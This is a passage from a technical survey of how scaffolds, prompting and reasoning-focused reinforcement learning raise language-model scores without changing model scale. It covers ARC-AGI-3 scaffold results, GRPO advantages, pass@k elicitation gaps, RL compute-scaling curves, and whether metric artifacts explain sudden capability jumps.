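ARC Prize found that a specialised scaffold could succeed on one game and fail on another. Before the launch, it had researchers build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. No choice of exponent in the scoring rule could produce that jump, because a score of zero would remain zero. On another game, the same model scored 0% both with and without the scaffold.

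*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 2,025 game evaluations, in which models wrote their own scaffolds without human help. Each model built a scaffold, played five development games with it, studied the records and revised the code, then repeated the cycle. Lehmann and Vahdati ran this process 27 times, across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and tested every version on twenty other games that were not used for the revisions.

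The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the other twenty. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped on new games on average. Fifteen of the 27 scaffolds improved and twelve got worse. In one case the score on the new games rose from 29% to 54% after the model revised how it managed memory and budgeted its moves. In another, revisions that limited the scaffold's memory cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score also fell, from 44% to 22%.

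Small changes in these scores mean little, because when Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished scaffold ten times on the same twenty games, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. The models never kept an earlier version, although they were allowed to. Picking the version that did best on the development games would have raised the average gain on the new games to 4.5 points, but the researchers thought of that rule only after seeing the results. All 25 games were public, so they may have been in some models' training data.

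This experiment tested only the models' own repeated tinkering with scaffolds. The Provider Adapter result is better evidence that a scaffold's benefit can carry over, because OpenAI had not designed its memory features for ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's gain was on semi-private games. There is also some evidence that gains from purpose-built systems can carry over. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses the fully private games, with a score of 72.6%, though specially trained models may have contributed as much as scaffolding.

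Memory may also explain part of the difference between scaffolds that models wrote and those that people guided. On the twenty games, the final scaffolds that Opus 5 wrote for itself at extra-high effort averaged 40%, while Tycho, which people guided, scored 100% on all 25 public games with the same model and effort. Tycho keeps a complete record of play and, by Lehmann and Vahdati's estimate, calls the model between 600 and 1,060 times per game. Opus's own scaffolds relied mainly on code written in advance and called the model 14 to 18 times. More calls can't be the whole explanation, because Retrodict, another scaffold that people guided, scored 99.9% with Sol for about $26 a game. Two of the scaffolds that Sol wrote for itself had cost more than that before any revision. The strength of the model also matters, since the scaffolds that Astra wrote for itself scored between 92.6% and 97.6%.

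## Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning

Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts and scaffolds. From late 2024 it sharply raised scores in mathematics and programming, at first using a few percent as much compute as pretraining. Scores usually rise gradually with the compute used for the reinforcement learning itself, although on some narrow tasks they stay near zero for hundreds of updates and then rise abruptly.

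### How the training works

During training, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a checking program gives correct attempts a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with above-average rewards for that problem more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximising the expected reward

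$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r]$$

where $x$ is a problem from the collection $D$, $y$ is an attempt, $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of attempts that a model with weights $\theta$ produces, and $r$ is the reward. A widely used algorithm called GRPO converts the rewards for $G$ attempts at one problem into "advantages", which determine how strongly each attempt influences the update:

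$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.9. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward depends on the final answer, not the individual reasoning steps, so the model can shift towards any style of reasoning that gets answers right, including much longer reasoning.

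### From GPT-4 to the first reasoning models

Post-training could produce large gains before reasoning models existed. In March 2024 METR tested versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks in areas such as programming, web research and estimation. In a simple scaffold, the base model completed 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30%. That difference was about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold.

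METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by adding tools for browsing and file editing, and by training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The earlier rise from 5% to 30% may be somewhat inflated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and chose tasks it expected to be the right difficulty for its agents. Still, the experiment suggests that the first competent round of post-training can matter far more than later scaffold adjustments.

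OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 together with R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek's comparison better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, since OpenAI has not published how o1 relates to GPT-4o.

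*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining. R1's reinforcement learning cost around $1 million, according to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model.

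### A gain of about ten times the compute

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models, which is how many times more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match them. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score. The estimated gain of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

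Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's Claude models. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning models had used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which allowed a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking. Epoch AI assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. With extended thinking off, it had about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. The two factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a little over threefold from each.

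Some of the half attributed to training came from longer answers, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used the same data to compare the models at equal length. He found the older model only slightly below the trend for the newer one, and concluded that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. But reinforcement learning had taught the model to make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Much of the benefit from extra tokens therefore depends on the training, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

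The headline figure has other weaknesses. Epoch AI had too few models to fit good curves for most companies, and it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Epoch AI also left other pretraining improvements out of the fitted curves, which it thinks could make the estimate too low. Some benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data.

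The gain also depended heavily on the task. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had matching pairs of models, including a creative-writing test and GeoBench, where models identify where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks favour reasoning models because questions with checkable answers are convenient both for testing models and for rewarding them during training.

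### What the base model can do in many attempts

Nathan Lambert's argument in Interconnects that reinforcement learning mainly draws out latent ability has a natural test. If a base model already has an ability but uses it rarely, it should succeed occasionally when given many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem on which each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$,

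$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With a single attempt the trained model looks far better, but with 100 attempts the base model solves more of the test.

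Yue and colleagues found this crossover repeatedly when they compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, average single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

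A model can guess the right answer despite faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers and found that it could easily have produced them, but they tested only two problems.

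Across six algorithms, pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. This difference is one way to measure an elicitation gap, although a user can benefit from 256 attempts only if they can tell which one is right.

A prompt can sometimes achieve a similar effect without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for Alibaba's Qwen3, gave the base model much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A single word seems unlikely to supply a mathematical skill the model lacked.

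### Abilities that the base model never showed

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, and some later experiments suggest that it can. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL, an earlier project with unusually long training, expanded what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did badly. Because ProRL used a large mixture of problems, it is difficult to tell what the model learned and why.

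Sun and colleagues therefore built a narrower test. They adapted a 2010 computer game, Manufactoria, in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers had just invented, so its pretraining text could not have contained any examples. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training on similar problems.

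Ordinary training failed here because no attempt succeeded, so every advantage was zero. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed, so that it could learn even from incorrect programs. Once the model began to produce complete solutions, they switched to the usual all-or-nothing reward.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make common successes more common. It doesn't prove that the solutions had zero probability beforehand, because a model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts would probably also have failed in all 12,800 attempts here. Even with this method, the model never produced a full solution on a harder family of factory problems, where the partial reward rose a little and then stalled.

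In another experiment, the same researchers trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised only separately, up from near zero. It almost never solved problems that needed a different approach, such as finding the starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat.

Three studies from 2026 help explain why the earlier results conflict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and gave them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, the pattern that Yue and colleagues had described. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training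 set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

A rise in pass@1024 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained a new ability. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1024 goes from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among a model's existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves. In the solutions they examined to 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new.

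Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where they could control everything the model saw. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it often promoted correct moves that had been improbable, but it also strengthened wrong moves. They counted a move as improbable if its probability was below 5%, a threshold high enough that most such moves could still turn up in a few hundred attempts, so promoting them is compatible with elicitation.

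In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If complete solutions already appear in its attempts, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If the model has the component skills but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed. If it lacks the component skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that performed every component reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked combinations fixed this.

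On Qu's account, the mathematics benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used mostly belong to the first case, and the factory problems probably to the second. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Most of the measured gains on standard benchmarks look like elicitation, while the clearest cases of new ability come from narrow tasks with specially designed rewards. However, the experiments involve small and medium-sized models, and leading companies train for far longer on a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that scaled-up reinforcement learning has let models do some long tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of extra inference compute.

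### Curves of score against compute

Whether the gain arrives suddenly is a separate matter from whether it is new. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores change as reinforcement learning proceeds. They describe the average success rate $R$ after compute $C$ by

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. On a logarithmic compute axis this is an S-shaped curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain requires multiplying compute by $81^{1/B}$, which is 81 when $B = 1$ and 9 when $B = 2$.

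In their largest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and measured its average success on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. Because the prediction came from data on the same run, it is strong evidence that the later rise in the score was smooth. It doesn't show whether the start was smooth, because they left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits to make them more stable.

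The curve is predictable only for a fixed training method. When Khatri and colleagues did one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision, the estimated performance ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings. A forecaster who knew only the old method's curve would have been wrong about the new one, so a better training method can still bring a surprising gain even if performance climbs smoothly under each method.

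Other researchers have found similar regularity over shorter ranges. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, which predicted mathematics scores well for up to nearly twice that compute but did worse on programming and planning. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added roughly the same number of points until the puzzles became too easy. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across eight models, the component of the weight change responsible for nearly all of the improvement grew linearly during training, so the researchers could extrapolate the final model from early checkpoints.

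The public evidence for OpenAI's models consists mainly of launch charts. Ord reads the o1 chart as showing that AIME scores rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking at the time of use. In a later chart for o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold. All three lines are fairly straight on a logarithmic axis. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as letting the model think for three times as many tokens.

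Epoch AI considers the data too thin for firm conclusions about these slopes and notes that better training methods can more than double them. The two sides disagree about the rate of return, but neither describes a sudden leap within training. As far as the charts show, the apparent jump from GPT-4o to o1 was a steady improvement over several orders of magnitude of compute, which OpenAI had completed before anyone outside saw the result.

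### Plateaus that end suddenly

Some training runs contain sudden gains. In the Manufactoria experiment, after the switch to the all-or-nothing reward, the model solved fewer than 1% of problems for about 450 steps. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%. On the bouncing-ball problems, the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. The researchers call this grokking, which means sudden learning after a long apparent plateau. A program had to pass every test to count as a success, so the scoring rule may have made the gains more abrupt.

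The learning process can also produce such a leap by itself. Suppose that a single adjustable number $\theta$ determines the probability of success, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and that training changes $\theta$ in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. Then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $p$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, because successes are rare and the algorithm has little to learn from. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 905 units of time, from 1% to 10% takes 95, and from 10% to 90% takes only 27. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, which would shorten the plateau without removing it. Raising the starting probability tenfold also shortens the plateau about tenfold, which may explain why the partial rewards helped so much.

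This model may explain why single tasks show sudden leaps while benchmarks show smooth curves. A problem with starting probability $p_0$ takes off after a time of roughly $1/p_0$. If a benchmark's problems have starting probabilities spread evenly over many powers of ten, about the same number take off with each tenfold increase in training, and the average score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is only a sketch, because real problems share one set of weights and progress on one can help or hurt another. But it fits a warning by Sun and colleagues that averages over mixed benchmarks can hide abrupt learning on the hardest problems.

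### A second scale axis

Reinforcement learning initially used so little of the total training compute that developers could increase it greatly without changing the total much. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that in 2025 reasoning training typically took between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, while training xAI's Grok 3 took more than $10^{26}$ in total. OpenAI increased its compute for reasoning training about tenfold from o1 to o3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months.

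| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Growth in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first two tenfold increases together about double total training compute, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute to end within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic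 were probably not far behind.

The shift toward post-training reduced total training compute for a while. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it could get better results by putting more post-training into a smaller model. Epoch expected the reduction to be temporary, since further increases in post-training would soon raise the total again.

Ord doubts that scaling up reinforcement learning can deliver much more progress. He combines older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference with the slopes in OpenAI's charts, and concludes that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next through reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in its compute. That is impossible once reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pretraining. His figure depends on a long series of rough conversions, and Epoch AI's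 objection about better training methods applies to it.

Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, a model can be scaled up substantially without new pretraining. R1-Zero's gain came from a few percent more training compute, so it can reasonably be called a jump at nearly fixed scale. A later model that improves because its developer used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning has been scaled up, just as it would have been if the extra compute had gone to pretraining.

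The two axes are also linked. In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining started higher and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For the smallest model that Shen and colleagues studied in this way, the best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. Their mathematics experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same dependence on pretraining. A developer who changes the base model therefore has to remeasure the curve of score against reinforcement learning compute.

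## Does the metric-artifact explanation cover jumps at fixed scale?

Someone who expects sudden gains in AI capability could answer the metric-artifact explanation with a short argument:

1. The explanation concerns how performance changes as models get bigger.
2. Elicitation advances raise performance while scale stays fixed.
3. The explanation therefore does not cover gains from elicitation.
4. Sudden gains in capability therefore remain possible.

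The first premise describes the original claim correctly, but the arithmetic behind that claim also holds at fixed scale, so a scoring rule can magnify a gain from a new prompt or scaffold too. The scoring rule can't explain every such gain, because a new tool sometimes makes one nearly impossible step of a task easy.

### What the original claim covers

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes and defined the abilities they doubted in terms of model scale. They did not examine whether a better prompt or scaffold could produce a misleading jump, so their conclusion, taken literally, does not apply to GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 8 fixed bugs to 54.

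In Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation, the exact-match score depends only on the length of the answer and $p$, the chance that the model gets a token right. Scale affects the score only by changing $p$. If a better prompt raises $p$, the score changes exactly as it would if a bigger model had raised $p$ by the same amount. Schaeffer and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their formula.

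*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines emergence more broadly. It treats an ability as a score that changes with some parameter, which may be training time, context length or the amount of post-training as well as model scale.

The mirage paper also warns that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few may look emergent by chance. The same risk applies to elicitation when a team tries dozens of scaffolds on several benchmarks and publishes the largest gain.

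### Whether scale stays fixed

The second premise is true of prompts and scaffolds, which do not change the model. It is only partly true of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, because developers can scale up that training itself.

Even when scale is fixed, the size of the gain can depend on it. Step-by-step prompting helped only models above a certain size. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues fitted a formula that combines the two influences:

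$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles that a model solves on the first attempt after reinforcement learning with compute $C$, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of compute. $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. Both $f$ and $g$ depend on pretraining. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the final score had a magnitude of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on $C_{\text{ref}}$. The fit comes from small models and holds only for puzzles that are neither too easy nor too hard for them.

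The curves in the original dispute also partly reflect elicitation. Havlík describes a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, which concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, some of those curves partly measured how much more large models benefit than small ones from one elicitation method, putting examples in the prompt. Havlík objects that this leaves it unclear what would count as a truly emergent ability. The finding also makes it harder to claim that the metric-artifact explanation applies to gains from scale but not to gains from elicitation, because the same data include both.

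### The arithmetic without a scale axis

Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right to finish a task, and it succeeds at each step with probability 0.90, independently of the others. Without changing the model's weights, its developer adds an automatic check that catches and repairs 70% of its mistakes, which raises per-step reliability to $0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.70 = 0.97$. The chance of finishing the task rises from $0.90^{20}$, or 12%, to $0.97^{20}$, or 54%.

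The same check looks more or less impressive depending on the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Success before | Success after | Rise | Expected failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 7 points | 0.1 → 0.03 |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 27 points | 0.5 → 0.15 |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 42 points | 2.0 → 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5% | 5 points | 10 → 3 |

The check removes 70% of the failures on individual steps, whatever the task's length. The 42-point rise on the 20-step task comes partly from the scoring rule, which gives no credit for 19 correct steps. The squared score in ARC-AGI-3 can similarly magnify a gain from a scaffold. The improvement is still real, because a user who needs all 20 steps will see the task succeed more than four times as often.

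Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same relationship as a length of task. If per-step reliability is $p$, the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ has about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. In the invented example, the longest task with a 50% chance of success grows from about 7 steps to about 23. Nothing in the formula refers to model size.

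Sinha and colleagues also measured a large difference between two models with the same pretraining. They gave each model a list of words with number values and asked it to add up the values of certain words. With 80% accuracy as the threshold, DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not add even four values, while R1, the reasoning version, could add more than 100. By the formula, V3's reliability at each addition was therefore below 94.6% and R1's was above 99.8%, so a difference of about five percentage points could explain a 25-fold difference in length. The formula may not describe V3 well, though, because a model that answers directly doesn't do the additions one at a time.

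### Five points or a 24-fold reduction

R1 is about five percentage points more reliable than V3, but V3's error rate is also at least 24 times R1's. Whether the underlying change was modest depends on which description is better.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides a more extreme case. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that attempt the whole puzzle in one go usually fail beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues wrote a scaffold around OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and left its weights unchanged. Each call gives the model the strategy and the current position, and the model returns one move. The scaffold repeats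 the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, and it discards replies that are too long or badly formatted. With $k = 3$, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

If each call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of completing $n$ moves is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-n}$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per call, roughly the level they observed for short replies, the formula gives:

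| Required lead, $k$ | Error rate per move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Going from a lead of one to a lead of three raises the accuracy of each move by less than 0.1 percentage points but cuts the error rate a millionfold. A sceptic who plots the accuracy could conclude that the jump from zero to 99.9% comes almost entirely from the all-or-nothing score, while someone who plots the error rate on a logarithmic axis could conclude that the scaffold made an enormous difference. Both measures are continuous and describe the same moves. Whether a jump counts as "metric-made" therefore depends on how we measure the underlying change, and the metric-artifact explanation doesn't determine which measure to use.

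### One missing step

Now suppose that 19 of the 20 steps already have a reliability of 0.97, while the last has a reliability of 0.02 because it needs a figure that the model never learned. A search tool raises that step to 0.97. These numbers are also invented, and the comparison with the first example is revealing:

| | Every step improves | One step was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability before | 0.90 on all 20 steps | 0.97 on 19 steps, 0.02 on one |
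| Reliability after | 0.97 on all 20 steps | 0.97 on all 20 steps |
| Average reliability | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.97 |
| Expected failed steps | 2.0 → 0.6 | 1.55 → 0.6 |
| Chance that all steps succeed | 12% → 54% | 1% → 54% |

In the missing-step case, overall success rises more even though average reliability rises less. A researcher who looked only at the average would see a five-point gain and might attribute the rest of the rise in overall success to the scoring rule, when one step had actually improved by 95 points.

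This has a precedent in the literature on scale. Zhao describes a model of training in which a network learns separate skills, starting with the most common. Its total loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks, so it can learn a rare skill all at once while its total loss barely changes.

Some evidence suggests that performance on single steps does jump at fixed scale. In the chess experiments, a model earns a reward only if every move in a puzzle is right. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues also tested whether training had simply strengthened the model's existing preferences by the same amount in every position. That explanation fit only moderately well, and the amount of strengthening varied widely between positions, so a single figure for reliability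 would have missed much of the change.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a programming problem that asked for the places where one text pattern occurs close to another. The base model compared the occurrences pair by pair in all 16 of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of 16 attempts. The base model may occasionally use binary search too, but the choice of method, one step in solving the problem, had clearly shifted a great deal.

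A sceptic could reply that the choice of what counts as one step is arbitrary. If the missing step consists of ten smaller ones that must all succeed, raising each one's probability of success from 0.68 to 0.997 raises that of the whole step from 0.02 to 0.97, so the jump is again a moderate improvement. This reply is reasonable when researchers can identify the smaller steps and measure them separately. Without such measurements, anyone could explain away any jump by imagining enough steps. The reply also fails if the original probability was exactly zero, because at least one of the smaller steps must then have had a probability of zero too. For example, a model without access to a private database can't retrieve a random password from it, however finely someone divides the task.

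### Errors that lead to more errors

Both 20-step examples assume that the steps are independent, but in real agents they often aren't. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares two runs of one task that began with the same four steps. One run finished in two more steps. The other took a wrong turn at step six, made 32 further tool calls and never wrote the required file.

Sinha and colleagues tested this kind of dependence. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better than smaller ones, but they did not handle records full of mistakes any better. The planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt helped models without reasoning.

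This is better support for the third statement in the argument than the original claim's wording. Reasoning and a shorter history fixed a weakness that more scale did not, so a gain from elicitation isn't always equivalent to increasing scale. It also means a scaffold could raise success on a long task by preventing one mistake from causing others, even if it didn't improve first-step accuracy.

### Why rescoring is not enough

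Schaeffer and colleagues could isolate the effect of the metric because they scored the same answers in two ways. An elicitation advance changes the answers, so a researcher would need to score both the old and new answers under a strict metric and a softer one. A large gain under the strict metric and a small gain under the softer one would mean that the strict metric had magnified the gain. But the missing-step example also fits this pattern, because its average reliability rises by only five points. Researchers using this test, which can expose a false jump in arithmetic, could therefore dismiss a real jump in a longer task.

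Softer metrics are also harder to define for agents. The sum of two numbers has one correct answer, so a researcher can count the wrong digits. But a software bug may have many valid fixes, and a patch that looks very different from the official one may work perfectly. Sinha and colleagues note that real tasks can have several correct plans, with different numbers of steps. If a new scaffold lets an agent finish in 12 steps instead of 40, a researcher can't compare the two runs step by step.

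Different kinds of partial credit can also give different results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents tried to improve on published AI research. They completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average but beat the strongest existing method on the main sub-task in only one of 15 runs. On four of the research tasks, between 84% and 87% of their tool calls ran without an error. That last figure isn't a measure of per-step reliability, because a command can run without an error and still make no progress on the task.

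### Scoring each step before and after

The most informative test is to measure each step under the old method and again under the new one. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) reports a similar test on models of different scales. Its 100 questions combine arithmetic with Korean customs, for example by asking for a holiday's date in the lunar calendar. Models trained with less than about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. GPT-4o compared each answer with a worked solution and recorded the step where the answer went wrong. Predictions based on the weaker models' results were accurate for the five strongest models at every step except the last.

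Son and colleagues conclude that the apparent jump probably comes from errors that accumulate over the steps. Their data don't clearly favor this explanation over a real jump at one step, which would also produce a surprise at only that step. They point out that the last step in one set of questions is a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability, and they expect a finer breakdown to show steady improvement throughout. They have not tested that, and the models came from several families with different training.

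For open-ended work, an evaluator can use milestones in place of steps. *DataClawBench* (2026), a test of financial data analysis, has a language model check whether an agent obtained certain intermediate results, whatever route it took. If the final answer is wrong, the judge looks for the earliest milestone that the agent missed. Let $q_i$ be the chance of reaching milestone $i$ for an agent that has reached all the earlier ones. With $m$ milestones, the chance of success is

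$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m$$

This holds even when the steps depend on one another, provided that every successful run passes the milestones in order. Writing $q_i'$ and $P'$ for the values under the new method gives

$$\ln\frac{P'}{P} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\frac{q_i'}{q_i}$$

so an evaluator can calculate how much of a jump comes from each milestone. In the first 20-step example every step contributes 5% of the total. In the second, the missing step contributes all of it. This breakdown is a proposal based on the rules of probability, not an established way to study elicitation.

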